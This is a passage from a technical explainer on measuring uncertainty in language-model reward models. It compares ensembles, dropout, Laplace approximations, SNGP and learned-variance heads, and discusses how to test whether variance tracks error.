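The usual fix is the term that pulls scores towards zero, a centring penalty on each training pair:

η × (r(x, winner) + r(x, loser))², where η is a small positive number

The penalty is zero when the two rewards are equal and opposite, such as 0.5 and −0.5, so it fixes the level of the rewards without restricting the margin between them. For the pair of responses 1 and 2, the squared sum is 9 for model A and 196 for model B. If the training data include all three possible pairs, the constant shift that minimizes each model's total penalty gives the centred values in the table. This shift doesn't change the Bradley–Terry loss.

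The penalty applies only to training prompts, so offsets may reappear on unfamiliar ones. A developer can remove their effect by computing the standard deviation of the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, because any offset cancels out. Reward models trained on direct ratings, such as labels for factual accuracy, don't have this problem because the ratings fix the absolute level of the reward.

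*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that preference data leave the uncertainty of a single response's reward ill-defined, because even unlimited pairs would not determine C(x). The paper therefore uses a model that scores pairs. The centring penalty makes single scores comparable by convention, but it does not show whether one prompt's responses are better overall than another's.

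### Ensembles of LoRA adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) greatly reduces the resources needed to train and store an ensemble. It freezes each pretrained weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer uses W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million weights, while B and A at rank 16 together contain 131,072, less than 1% as many.

*RewardUQ* uses eight adapters of rank 16, each with its own linear head. The developer needs only one copy of the pretrained model, but scoring each response still takes eight passes through it because each adapter changes the calculations inside the network.

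Since the adapters change the embedding, their variance can reflect some uncertainty about it. But every member is a small modification of the same pretrained model, and in the usual set-up one of each adapter's two thin matrices starts at zero, so all the members begin with the same embedding. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, note that other researchers have criticised ordinary LoRA ensembles as too homogeneous and proposed a training term that makes the adapters more diverse. Such a term increases disagreement, but a developer would still have to check that the members disagree on responses where the scores are wrong.

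### Ensembles of small heads

An option that takes less compute is to freeze the whole language model and train several heads on its embedding. *RewardUQ* uses 20 heads, each a small network with two layers of 128 units. With a 4,096-entry embedding, each head has about 540,000 weights. The language model processes each response once and all 20 heads reuse the result, so the extra compute per score is negligible.

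In return, feature collapse affects all 20 heads alike, so their disagreement cannot reveal a difference that the embedding has lost.

Heads this small may also all make the same predictions. With linear heads and the usual penalty that pulls weights towards zero, the loss has a single minimum, so twenty heads trained to completion would have identical weights. Their predictions would then have zero variance on every input, even those unlike any in the training data.

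*RewardUQ* addresses this by pulling each head towards its own random starting weights instead of towards zero. Strong evidence from the preference pairs outweighs this pull and brings the heads together, but where the pairs provide no evidence, the heads keep their initial differences. In the earlier example, the training pairs differ in detail but never in verse. Linear heads trained on them would end up with similar weights for detail but keep 20 different random weights for verse, so their scores for a strongly versified answer would differ. The size of that difference depends on the range of starting weights, which the developer has to choose, just as a Bayesian has to choose a prior.

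The pull towards the starting weights may also limit offsets. *RewardUQ* searched for the best training settings for ten language models, with and without the centring penalty. For three of the models, the best settings had no centring penalty but kept this pull. Centring may therefore matter less for this kind of ensemble than for others.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Monte Carlo dropout is the dropout method from the classifier tests. Developers normally use dropout only during training, but here they leave it on while scoring each response several times, so they need only one trained model.

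The version in *RewardUQ* has no separate reward head. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs directly. The trained policy then implies a reward:

r(x, y) = λ log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + a constant for the prompt

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the trained policy gives the response, π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the original policy gives it, and λ sets the scale. The constant is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels in comparisons between them. Dropout acts just before the layer that produces the probabilities, so the rest of the network runs once and only that layer runs 20 times, once for each random dropout mask.

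Dropout varies the features in use but not the trained weights. With a linear reward head, its variance has a simple formula. If each feature has probability q of being switched off, and the remaining features are scaled up to compensate, then

variance = q/(1 − q) × [(θ₁z₁)² + (θ₂z₂)² + …]

where each θ is a weight and each z the corresponding feature. The formula contains no count of the training pairs. In the example with detail and verse, the fitted weights are 1 for detail and 0 for verse. With q = 0.1, an answer with detail 5 and no verse has a standard deviation of 1.67 whether there were 100 training pairs or 10,000. An answer with verse 5 and no detail has a standard deviation of 0, although the data contain no information about verse. The Bayesian linear head gives that answer a standard deviation of 5.

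Dropout in earlier layers does not follow this formula, and in the classifier tests it performed much better under distribution shift than dropout before the last layer alone. The variance it produces still depends partly on the dropout rate, which is a training setting and does not measure how much data there was.

### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation, the method behind the Bayesian linear head, obtains a variance from one trained reward model instead of a sample of models. It uses a matrix H, which describes how sharply the loss curves upwards around the trained weights. In directions where the loss curves sharply, a small change to the weights would make the model fit the data much worse, so the data determine the weights well in those directions.

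Calculating H for the whole model is impractical because H has a row and a column for every weight. For 7 billion weights, that would be 49 billion billion entries. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) mention two further obstacles in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*. The calculation requires a full pass over a dataset that grows as new preferences arrive, and H may have negative curvature in some directions, which would imply a negative variance.

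Cercola and colleagues therefore apply the method only to the final layer. Their reward model is based on Pythia-70M, a small language model, and its head has about 512 weights, so H has about 262,000 entries and they can compute it exactly. Hahami and colleagues explain that scoring a response this way needs one pass through the language model and one matrix-vector product. With 4,096 features, the product takes about 17 million multiplications, compared with billions for the language model.

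The variance from the final layer covers only uncertainty in the weights on the features. It treats the embedding as certain and the linear form as correct. It also describes only one minimum of the training loss, whereas the members of a full ensemble can reach different minima.

Yang and colleagues extend the method to LoRA adapters. After ordinary training, they compute

variance = gᵀΣg

where each entry of g is the rate at which the reward changes when one adapter weight changes, and Σ is the covariance of the adapter weights. The variance is high when a score depends heavily on weights that the preference pairs left poorly determined. Because the adapters help to produce the embedding, the result includes some uncertainty about the embedding as well. Scoring costs more than with a linear head, since obtaining g requires a backward pass through the network. The exact Σ for a million adapter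 weights would have a trillion entries, so large models need an approximation to it.

The formula also assumes that the reward changes linearly with the weights. This is reasonable for small changes in the weights but less so in directions where the data allow large ones, which are the directions that produce high variance.

Yang and colleagues also apply the approximation to each member of an ensemble. They treat the members' errors as independent, so the average of n rewards has variance (Λ₁ + … + Λₙ)/n², where Λᵢ is the variance for member i. For five members with a variance of 1 each, the result is 0.2 whether their scores are identical or far apart, so the formula omits disagreement between members. The calculated variance also shrinks as members are added, even though models trained on the same pairs are likely to share some of their errors. Adding the variance of the members' scores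 to the average of the Λᵢ would count both kinds of uncertainty without assuming independence.

### SNGP

The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) is designed to be distance-aware. A constraint on the network is meant to keep different inputs apart in the embedding, and the output layer approximates a Gaussian process. Xu and colleagues apply SNGP to a model that reads a prompt and two responses together and predicts the difference between the responses' rewards. They train the model on each pair in both orders so that it does not favour the first response.

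The constraint limits how much certain layers can stretch their inputs. Xu and colleagues apply it to the linear output layer of each transformer block, the repeating unit of a language model. Other parts of the block remain unconstrained, so the network as a whole is not guaranteed to preserve distances between inputs.

The output layer converts the embedding h into a new set of features:

φ(h) = a × cos(Wh + b)

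The matrix W and the vector b contain random numbers that never change, and a sets the scale. The predicted reward difference is a weighted sum of these features, and training adjusts the weights in the sum along with the language model. One more pass over the data then computes the covariance of those weights, using the same kind of formula as the Bayesian linear head. The uncertainty of a pair is

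u = √(1 + λ φᵀΣφ)

where Σ is the covariance and λ is a scaling factor. The model divides its predicted reward difference by u. A raw difference of 3 implies a preference probability of 95% when u is 1, but only 73% when u is 3, so predictions for unfamiliar pairs move towards 50%.

The features in φ are cosines, which lie between −1 and 1, so the length of φ is bounded. The uncertainty is therefore bounded too, as in an exact Gaussian process, whereas a linear head's uncertainty can grow without limit. Because the number of features is finite, the model can still become overconfident in gaps in its data.

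Each pair needs only one pass through one model, but eight responses form 28 pairs, while an ordinary reward model would need only eight scores. The result also does not show which of the two responses is unfamiliar.

### Why larger models may disagree less

Members of an ensemble can disagree less, even when the training data stay the same, if each member is itself an average of several models. If M independent models give scores with variance v, the average of their scores has variance v/M. For example, if v is 4 and each member averages 16 models, the standard deviation between members is 0.5 instead of 2, because the variance between members leaves out most of the disagreement between the individual models.

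Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, calls this epistemic uncertainty collapse and suggests that something similar happens inside a single large network. A wide layer sums the outputs of many units, so a large network may already behave like an average of many smaller ones.

Kirsch first tested explicit ensembles of ensembles. In a toy problem, small networks learned a sine curve from four noisy points. Kirsch averaged their predictions within ten groups and increased the size of each group from 1 network to 64. Disagreement between the groups fell steadily, including in the gaps between the points. Random forests, which are averages of decision trees, behaved the same way.

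Another test divided 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 into groups, ranging from 24 groups of one to 2 groups of twelve. As the groups grew, they disagreed less with each other about photographs of house numbers, which were absent from the training data, and their disagreement became slightly worse at detecting those photographs. Kirsch considers the decline in detection large enough to separate the best methods from simple baselines, but some of it may be sampling error, since the number of groups compared fell from 24 to 2.

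The evidence about single networks comes mainly from classifiers trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Kirsch trained ensembles of ten networks at several widths and measured their disagreement with mutual information, which is zero when all the networks predict the same probabilities. The unfamiliar images were pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. The AUROC measures how well the disagreement separates them from the digits:

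| Width of networks | Disagreement on digits | Disagreement on clothing | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.0397 | 0.228 | 0.824 |
| 8× | 0.0182 | 0.162 | 0.842 |
| 128× | 0.0096 | 0.110 | 0.848 |

Accuracy on the digits barely changed, from 98.0% to 98.5%. Disagreement fell by a factor of about four on the digits and two on the clothing, but it still separated the two, and the AUROC rose slightly. In this case the collapse shrank the uncertainty without making it less useful for ranking. Kirsch notes that other researchers found a significant loss of detection performance in similar ensembles trained on CIFAR-10, so collapse may sometimes make the ranking worse.

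To look for hidden ensembles, Kirsch trained ten masks for one wide digit classifier, each keeping a different part of its weights. The ten resulting sub-networks disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained wide networks. This shows that a single network can contain parts that work as different models, but not that averaging over such parts caused the collapse. When Kirsch split large pretrained image models in a similar way, the results were mixed, and calibration got worse for some models.

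Kirsch also suggests a connection to the theory of infinitely wide networks, but describes it as speculative. In the standard version of the theory, these networks start as different random functions and, after training, still differ somewhat on inputs away from the training data. Kirsch's claim that all random starting points lead to the same function is therefore too strong.

None of these experiments used reward models. If the effect carries over to them, a large reward model's lower variance would not show that it had learned more about the responses. A variance threshold chosen for a small reward model could also let through too many unfamiliar responses when applied to a large one.

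Standard deviations from different methods are not directly comparable either. To form confidence bounds, *RewardUQ* goes two standard deviations either side of the score for head ensembles and dropout, but only half of one for the Bayesian linear head. The table lists the methods roughly from most to least expensive:

| Method | Cost | What varies | Distance-aware? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrain ensemble | K pretraining runs and K finetuning runs; K passes per score | All weights, from the start of pretraining | No |
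| Finetune ensemble | K finetuning runs; K passes per score | Changes made in finetuning, and the head | No |
| LoRA ensemble | K cheaper finetuning runs; K passes per score | Adapters and heads | No |
| Laplace on LoRA adapters | One finetuning run and a covariance calculation; a forward and a backward pass per score | Adapter weights near one minimum | Partly, through the gradients g |
| SNGP on pairs | One finetuning run and an extra pass over the data; one pass per pair | Weights of the output layer | Yes, by design, up to a ceiling |
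| Head ensemble | K small heads; one pass per score | Heads only | No, though pulling heads towards their starting weights helps |
| Dropout before the last layer | One finetuning run; one pass and K repeats of the last layer per score | Which features are switched on | No |
| Laplace on a linear head | One head and a covariance calculation; one pass and a matrix product per score | Weights of the head | Partly, in directions of the embedding that the pairs left open |

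## Variance that the reward model predicts for itself

Some reward models output a variance along with the reward. For each response, the head produces a mean reward μ and a standard deviation s. Here, "learned variance" refers to s², a single model's estimate of how much a response's reward varies, for example from rater to rater, whereas predictive variance is the spread between models. Learned variance takes one pass through one model and almost no extra compute, so it would require the least compute of all the options if s showed how far to trust μ.

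### Training the head on preferences

The Bradley–Terry model is equivalent to assuming that raters perceive a response's quality as its reward plus a random error, with the same spread of errors for every response. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats it as a special case of a model that learns a whole distribution of quality for each response. A mean-and-variance head is less flexible than this broader model because it assumes a normal distribution and learns only its mean and variance.

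Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, train such a head on ordinary preference pairs. They assume that the rewards of responses A and B come from two independent normal distributions. The difference z between the rewards is then also normal, with mean μ_A − μ_B and variance s_A² + s_B². Averaging the sigmoid over this distribution gives the chance of preferring A:

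P(A preferred to B) = ∫ σ(z) N(z; μ_A − μ_B, s_A² + s_B²) dz

Here N(z; m, v) is the normal density with mean m and variance v. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability of the rater's choice. The integral has no simple formula, so Sun and colleagues estimate it from random values of z.

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Clicks to Preference*, use a similar model to choose which follow-up questions a chatbot should suggest. They found the random sampling inefficient and replaced it with an approximation:

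P(A preferred to B) ≈ σ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(1 + (π/8)(s_A² + s_B²)) )

The approximation makes the role of the variance easy to see. A larger spread shrinks the margin and pulls the probability towards 50%.

### Why the variance emerges

The model learns s without any labels for it. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the curvature of the sigmoid, which bends downwards above zero and upwards below it. If the model gives the preferred response the higher mean, z is centred above zero and spreading it out lowers the average of the sigmoid, so training narrows the distributions. If the model has the pair in the wrong order, z is centred below zero and spreading it out raises the average, so training widens the distributions.

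The approximation gives these values for a margin of 2 in either direction, where the combined spread is √(s_A² + s_B²):

| Order of the pair | Combined spread | Probability of the rater's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| Right | 3 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0.12 | 2.13 |
| Wrong | 3 | 0.28 | 1.27 |

Widening the distributions raises the loss by 0.20 on a pair the model orders correctly and lowers it by 0.86 on a pair it orders incorrectly. At this margin, a spread of 3 gives a lower average loss than no spread if raters disagree with the model on more than about 19% of similar pairs.

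The learned variance thus mainly describes noise in the labels. If raters split 72 to 28 on one kind of pair and the margin stays at 2, the best spread is about 3 whether the data contain a hundred such pairs or a million. The variance of the Bayesian linear head, by contrast, would shrink as the pairs accumulated. The learned variance also includes any systematic misfit, as the aleatoric estimate did in the experiment by Jiménez and colleagues. *RewardUQ* classifies mean-and-variance models as methods for aleatoric uncertainty and excludes them from its comparison of methods for epistemic uncertainty.

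### Responses unlike the training data

The loss depends on s only at the training responses. Anywhere else, s is whatever the network happens to extrapolate, just as μ is.

In the earlier example with two features, detail and verse, suppose the head computes log s = a + b × detail + c × verse. All the training answers are prose, so verse is zero in every pair and the preference loss never changes c from its starting value. An answer with verse 5 gets an s 2.7 times that of similar prose if c starts at 0.2, but only 0.37 times if c starts at −0.2. The Bayesian linear head gives high variance when the data leave a weight undetermined, whereas this head uses one arbitrary value for the weight, and its output doesn't show that the data didn't support that value.

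Extrapolation can also go wrong along a feature that the data cover. Suppose raters agree more about detailed answers, so that a is 0 and b is −0.5. Then s falls from 1 at detail 0 to 0.61 at detail 1. It falls to 0.08 for an answer padded to detail 5, so the model would be most confident about the answers furthest from its data.

The same failure occurs in ordinary regression. *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training* (2022) reports that a standard learned variance, tested on a noisy curve, did not extrapolate correctly beyond the data. Its remedy was to train on artificial inputs from outside the data as well, so that the uncertainty there returned to its prior level.

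Sun and colleagues nevertheless claim that their model detects unfamiliar inputs. Its uncertainty was lower on the chat questions in RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs, than on five specialised datasets: two of mathematics, one of legal questions, one in Chinese and one in Japanese. An ensemble of five Bradley–Terry models showed about the same uncertainty on all of these data, and so did a multi-head model whose heads output variances.

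However, the uncertainty in this test is not s. Sun and colleagues argue that a wide distribution is still fairly certain if it lies far from all the others, so they measure how much two reward distributions overlap:

overlap = √(2s₁s₂ / (s₁² + s₂²)) × e^(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(s₁² + s₂²)))

The overlap is 1 for identical distributions and close to 0 for distributions that are far apart. The uncertainty of a response is its average overlap with many other responses, and the uncertainty of a dataset is the average overlap among its own responses.

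This measure can rise without any change in s. If every s is 1, the overlap is 0.14 when two means differ by 4 and 0.88 when they differ by 1. RewardBench's chat questions pair good answers with bad ones, and the model ranked 96.4% of those pairs correctly, so its means were probably well separated. The means would be closer together on a set of legal answers of similar quality, or on unfamiliar text if the scores drifted towards a constant, as Kang and colleagues observed in other networks. The experiment therefore shows that the model separated responses less clearly on the unfamiliar datasets, but not that the learned variance was higher there.

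The same problem affects a second test, in which Sun and colleagues reversed some of the training labels. Uncertainty rose as the reversed share approached one half and fell once most of the labels were reversed, as a measure of label noise should. But with half the labels reversed, there is no consistent order to learn, so the means would move closer together and the overlap would rise even if s stayed the same.

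Using the overlap as a penalty in reinforcement learning has a further drawback, because a high score can make a response count as more certain even when its distribution is much wider. Suppose the earlier responses all have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Another response like them has an overlap of 1, while a response with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 5 has an overlap of only 0.44 and so counts as more certain. An over-optimised response could escape the penalty through its high score.

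The penalty did help in practice. Sun and colleagues trained a small policy and measured how often a judge model preferred its answers to GPT-4o's:

| Reward used in training | Highest win rate | Steps to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry model | 49.1% | 640 |
| Lowest score in an ensemble of five | 50.3% | 896 |
| Mean reward minus overlap penalty | 54.7% | 960 |

Using s as the penalty worked less well than using the overlap. These results support the penalty as a training method, but they don't show whether the responses it discouraged were the unfamiliar ones. Yin and colleagues subtract s from the reward. To keep the policy away from unfamiliar text, they add a separate term based on how improbable the text is under the original policy. Hahami and colleagues consider a variance penalty useful only if the variance tracks epistemic uncertainty, and they recommend getting the variance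 from ensembles or a Bayesian last layer.

### What choices cannot reveal

Preferences do not determine the learned variance, even on familiar responses. In the table of losses, a margin of 2 with a spread of 3 gives the preferred response a 72% chance, as does a margin of 0.94 with no spread.

The problem is easiest to see in a version of the model without the sigmoid, in which a rater simply chooses the response whose random reward is higher:

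P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A choice reveals only the difference between the means relative to the combined spread, so quite different settings can give the same probability:

| Setting | μ_A | μ_B | s_A | s_B | Margin ÷ combined spread | P(A preferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 76% |
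| 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.71 | 76% |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.71 | 76% |

A cautious developer might rank responses by μ − s. Response A then ranks higher in the first two settings, scoring 0 against B's −1 and 0 against B's −3, but B ranks higher in the third, scoring −0.2 against A's −0.4. All three settings fit the preference data for this pair equally well, so the developer cannot use those data to choose between the responses.

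Comparing A and B with other responses could rule out the third setting, but it could never distinguish the first from the second, because multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number changes no choice probability. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves this.

The sigmoid in Sun and colleagues' model adds noise of a fixed size, but under the approximation above, this does not determine the scale of the means and variances. Multiplying every mean by a number c greater than 1 and replacing every variance s² by c²s² + 4(c² − 1)/π leaves all the probabilities unchanged. For example, the means can double while every standard deviation goes from 1 to 2.8. Any fitted model therefore has equivalents with larger variances and the same loss.

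This may be why Yin and colleagues found that the original loss tended to push s upwards and made training unstable. For each response, they add a term proportional to s² − 2 ln s, which is smallest at s = 1. The term stabilises training but sets the scale of s by convention, so an s of 1 means "typical for this model" and cannot be read as a margin of error.

### Fixing the variance with anchors

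Fang and colleagues add information about single responses. Each response in an extra dataset has two labels, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. In effect, the labels grade it as bad, normal or good. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of exceeding the two thresholds, and z₁ and z₂ are the points at which Φ equals q₁ and q₂, then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + s z₁

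Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If a response exceeds the lower threshold 84% of the time and the higher one 16% of the time, then z₁ = 1 and z₂ = −1, so its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. If the probabilities are instead 69% and 31%, then z₁ = 0.5 and z₂ = −0.5, so the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2. The thresholds give the reward scale a fixed unit, which comparisons do not. They work best when they are far enough apart that the labels are not nearly redundant, but not so extreme that almost every response gets the same grade.

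In a simulation with known means and variances, the method recovered both. The proof that two thresholds are enough applies only to responses from the same distribution as the data, so the method determines the scale of s but does not make s reliable on unfamiliar responses.

In the theory, each grade is a random draw from the distribution of quality, as if a different rater judged the response each time. Few preference datasets contain such grades, so for the experiments on real data, Fang and colleagues scored responses with an existing reward model or with DeepSeek models acting as judges, and set the grade thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores. Each response therefore has one score from one source, and its grade is fixed rather than random. The probabilities q₁ and q₂ then measure how well the network can predict that source, which may have little to do with how much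 people disagree.

Accuracy was often higher with anchors. On RewardBench, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on the MultiPref dataset had an accuracy of 71.7% as a Bradley–Terry model, 73.2% as a mean-and-variance model without anchors, and between 78.4% and 82.1% with anchors. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on another dataset had an accuracy of 88.2% without anchors and between 87.6% and 88.8% with them. Some of the larger gains may come from the extra supervision itself, because the reward model that supplied the grades scores 93.1% on the same benchmark. Giving a Bradley–Terry model the same grades would help to show how much of the gain comes from that supervision.

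The predicted means and standard deviations were strongly correlated without anchors, and less so with them. Fang and colleagues also used the model for best-of-n, ranking responses by different quantiles of their reward distributions. Ranking by lower quantiles, which penalises a large s, selected responses that a separate reward model scored higher. So s carried some useful information about these responses, however it should be interpreted.

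### Attribute ratings and an ensemble

The *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* of Lou and colleagues avoids the identification problem by training on ratings instead of choices. Its data are responses from HelpSteer 2, a public dataset that rates attributes such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. The head outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each attribute, and a weighted sum of the attribute scores gives the reward. For a rating R, the loss is, up to a constant,

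loss = ln s + (R − μ)² / (2s²)

If similar responses receive ratings of 1 and 3 equally often, the best fit is μ = 2 and s = 1. Doubling both would fit the ratings worse, so the rating scale fixes the variance. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* that training with this kind of loss can still go wrong. A response with a large s has little influence on μ, because the loss divides its error by s². The network can therefore predict a large s in a region it fits badly and stop improving there. Seitzer and colleagues reduce the problem by giving points with a large s more weight.

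Lou and colleagues also tried a loss that squares the difference between the rating and a score sampled from the predicted distribution. On average, this loss equals (R − μ)² + s², so training lowers s on every example, however noisy the ratings are. s fell to about 0.01. This version was more accurate on RewardBench than the first (92.9% against 91.7% with one base model), and they suggest that its s reflects how familiar an input is. It might do so weakly, since training directly lowers s only on the training inputs, but weights shared between inputs would lower it elsewhere too. Lou and colleagues used the first loss for their experiments on uncertainty.

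To estimate epistemic uncertainty, Lou and colleagues train three of these models with different random seeds. The two parts of the system answer different questions:

- A model's learned variance estimates how much ratings would vary for a response like this one.
- The largest gap between the three models' rewards indicates whether another model trained on the same ratings would score the response differently.

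They also use a third measure, the largest learned variance among the three models, intended to cover both kinds of uncertainty. This measure can completely miss disagreement between the models. If the models predict means of 0, 3 and 6, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, the largest gap is 6 but the largest learned variance is only 0.25.

To test the system on unfamiliar inputs, Lou and colleagues compared multiplication problems with random numbers, such as 21343 × 39414, with examples from the training data. All the uncertainty measures were higher on the multiplication problems, including the learned variance of a single model. However, the paper lists only three examples of each kind, and the familiar ones had consistent ratings, so the loss would produce a low learned variance on them anyway. The three listed answers to the multiplication problems are all correct, and a good reward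 model would score them highly, so high uncertainty on them is at most a sign of unfamiliarity.

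## Testing whether high variance goes with large error

High variance on an unfamiliar response is most useful if the score is also likely to be wrong. To test this, researchers compare each score's variance with its error. Measuring the error requires an independent estimate of the response's quality.

### A reference for the truth

Nobody can observe the true reward of a response, so every test relies on a substitute. Human preferences are the most direct one, but they are noisy. If a reward model gives response A a 60% chance of being preferred and the rater picks B, the 60% may still have been right. A single choice shows whether the rater preferred the response the model scored higher, but not how far the predicted probability was from the true one.

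Researchers can avoid this noise by using an oracle, a reward model that stands in for the raters. The oracle gives an exact probability for every pair, so they can calculate the error of each prediction. But the oracle's own mistakes count as truth. If it overrates long answers as much as the models under test do, the test will show no error on a padded answer. In mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer instead, though only for correctness.

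Preference data don't determine the absolute level of rewards, so error should be measured on the margin between two responses' rewards or on the preference probability, unless the reward model was trained on ratings.

### Calibration and ranking

Calibration is how well stated confidence matches actual accuracy on average. A developer who wants to filter or penalise individual scores also needs ranking, meaning that wrong predictions should have higher variance than right ones.

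The table shows ten pairs of responses and two ensembles that predict the same probabilities but have different standard deviations:

| Pair | Stated confidence | Favourite won? | Standard deviation, ensemble A | Standard deviation, ensemble B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | Yes | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 80% | Yes | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 80% | No | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 80% | Yes | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 80% | Yes | 0.5 | 0.4 |
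| 6 | 80% | Yes | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 80% | Yes | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 80% | No | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 80% | Yes | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 80% | Yes | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Eight of the ten favourites won, so both ensembles are perfectly calibrated. But ensemble A's standard deviations don't help find the two mistakes. A random wrong prediction has a higher standard deviation than a random right one half of the time, so the AUROC is 0.5. If a developer kept the five pairs with the lowest standard deviations, four of the five predictions would be right, the same share as among all ten. Ensemble B has an AUROC of 1, and the five predictions with the lowest standard deviations are all right.

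We should not expect real variances to do as well as ensemble B, even if they are exactly correct. A standard deviation describes the typical size of an error, and any particular error may be small by luck. If errors are normally distributed around zero, a score with a standard deviation of 2 has a larger error than one with a standard deviation of 1 only about 70% of the time. If the larger standard deviation is 3 instead of 2, this rises to about 80%.

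### Familiar and shifted data

Mixing familiar and shifted responses can make variance look better at detecting errors than it is. Suppose a reward model gets 10 of 100 familiar pairs wrong and 40 of 100 shifted pairs wrong, and its variance is 1 for every familiar pair and 2 for every shifted one. Over all 200 pairs, the AUROC for detecting errors is 0.70. Within each set it is 0.5, because every pair in the set has the same variance. A developer could use this variance to recognize that a batch of responses is unfamiliar, but not to find which of its scores are wrong. In reinforcement learning, the policy learns largely from differences between its own responses to the same prompt, so the result within the shifted set matters more.

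An early study of reward models under distribution shift, by LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, shows why the kind of shift matters too. They tested a reward model on human preferences between English summaries, then translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German:

| Prompts | Summaries | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
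|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 0.145 |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 0.108 |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 0.200 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 0.198 |

Translating the summaries reduced accuracy about three times as much as translating the prompts did. It also worsened calibration, whereas translating only the prompts improved it slightly.

In a second experiment, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced random words in the summaries. With moderate damage, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. With heavy damage, confidence had also fallen far enough that calibration was better than on the original text. This may only mean that the model was close to guessing and gave probabilities near 50%. They also caution that the raters' preferences may no longer apply to heavily damaged summaries. Still, a test that included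 only ordinary text and gibberish would have missed the overconfidence at moderate damage.

The study used the confidence of a single model, not the variance across several. To detect shifted inputs, it used an "energy score", −log(e^r₁ + e^r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two responses. The score separated translated summaries from English ones with an AUROC of 0.73. But it treats pairs with low rewards as unfamiliar and pairs with high rewards as familiar, so it would probably miss an over-optimised response.

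### Comparing an ensemble with an oracle

The first direct test of variance in language reward models had a negative result. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, built ensembles by finetuning language models with 117 million, 417 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They trained each member on a random half of the comparisons, with double weight on each.

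The data were human choices between two summaries of a Reddit post, with 92,858 comparisons for training and 50,719 for testing. Another 2,284 comparisons between summaries of news articles served as data from a shifted distribution.

Gleave and Irving first tried the variance in active learning, where a model's uncertainty determines which examples people label next. If high variance marks a gap in what the model has learned, labelling high-variance pairs should improve it faster than labelling random ones. Their procedure repeatedly drew 16 pairs at random and requested the label of one, up to a total of 4,096 labels. They compared four ways of choosing that pair:

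- at random
- the pair with a predicted probability closest to 50%
- the pair with the highest variance in predicted probability across the ensemble
- the pair with the highest reward according to a randomly chosen member (Thompson sampling)

Over five training runs with the 417-million-parameter model, no method did significantly better than random choice on either the Reddit or the news summaries.

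Choosing pairs near 50% may have failed because raters were split over many of them, so the labels were mostly noise. Ensemble variance is supposed to avoid this problem by isolating epistemic uncertainty. The failure of choosing pairs by variance could mean that the variance estimated uncertainty poorly, that the selection rule was bad, or that all the pairs were about equally informative.

To separate these explanations, Gleave and Irving trained an oracle reward model on all the human comparisons, treated its probabilities as the truth, and drew new labels at random from those probabilities. They then trained ensembles on part of the relabelled data. For each test pair, they measured the error as the KL divergence between the ensemble's prediction and the oracle's. The error is 0 if the two probabilities match, and a little under 0.2 if the oracle gives response A a 70% chance and the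 ensemble gives it 40%.

The test measured the rank correlation between variance and error, which is 1 if ranking the pairs by either one gives the same order and 0 if the two are unrelated. The correlation rose from 0.25 with 3 ensemble members to 0.36 with 42, the highest correlation in the study. It also rose modestly with model size. Training members on different data gave slightly higher correlations, but the difference was not statistically significant.

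A rank correlation of 0.36 between variance and error is only slightly better than none. If the two followed a joint normal distribution after suitable rescaling, then of two pairs chosen at random, the one with the higher variance would have the larger error about 62% of the time, compared with 58% for a correlation of 0.25 and 50% for chance. Even a correct variance might reach only 70% or 80%, so the shortfall is smaller than 0.36 suggests, but many large errors still occur where the variance is low.

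Some of the improvement with more members probably comes from more precise variance estimates. By the earlier formula, the relative error of these estimates is 100% with 3 members and 22% with 42. Gleave and Irving extrapolate that thousands of members might be enough for good estimates. This seems optimistic, because adding members reduces only sampling error, which is already fairly small at 42 unless the pairs' true variances are very similar.

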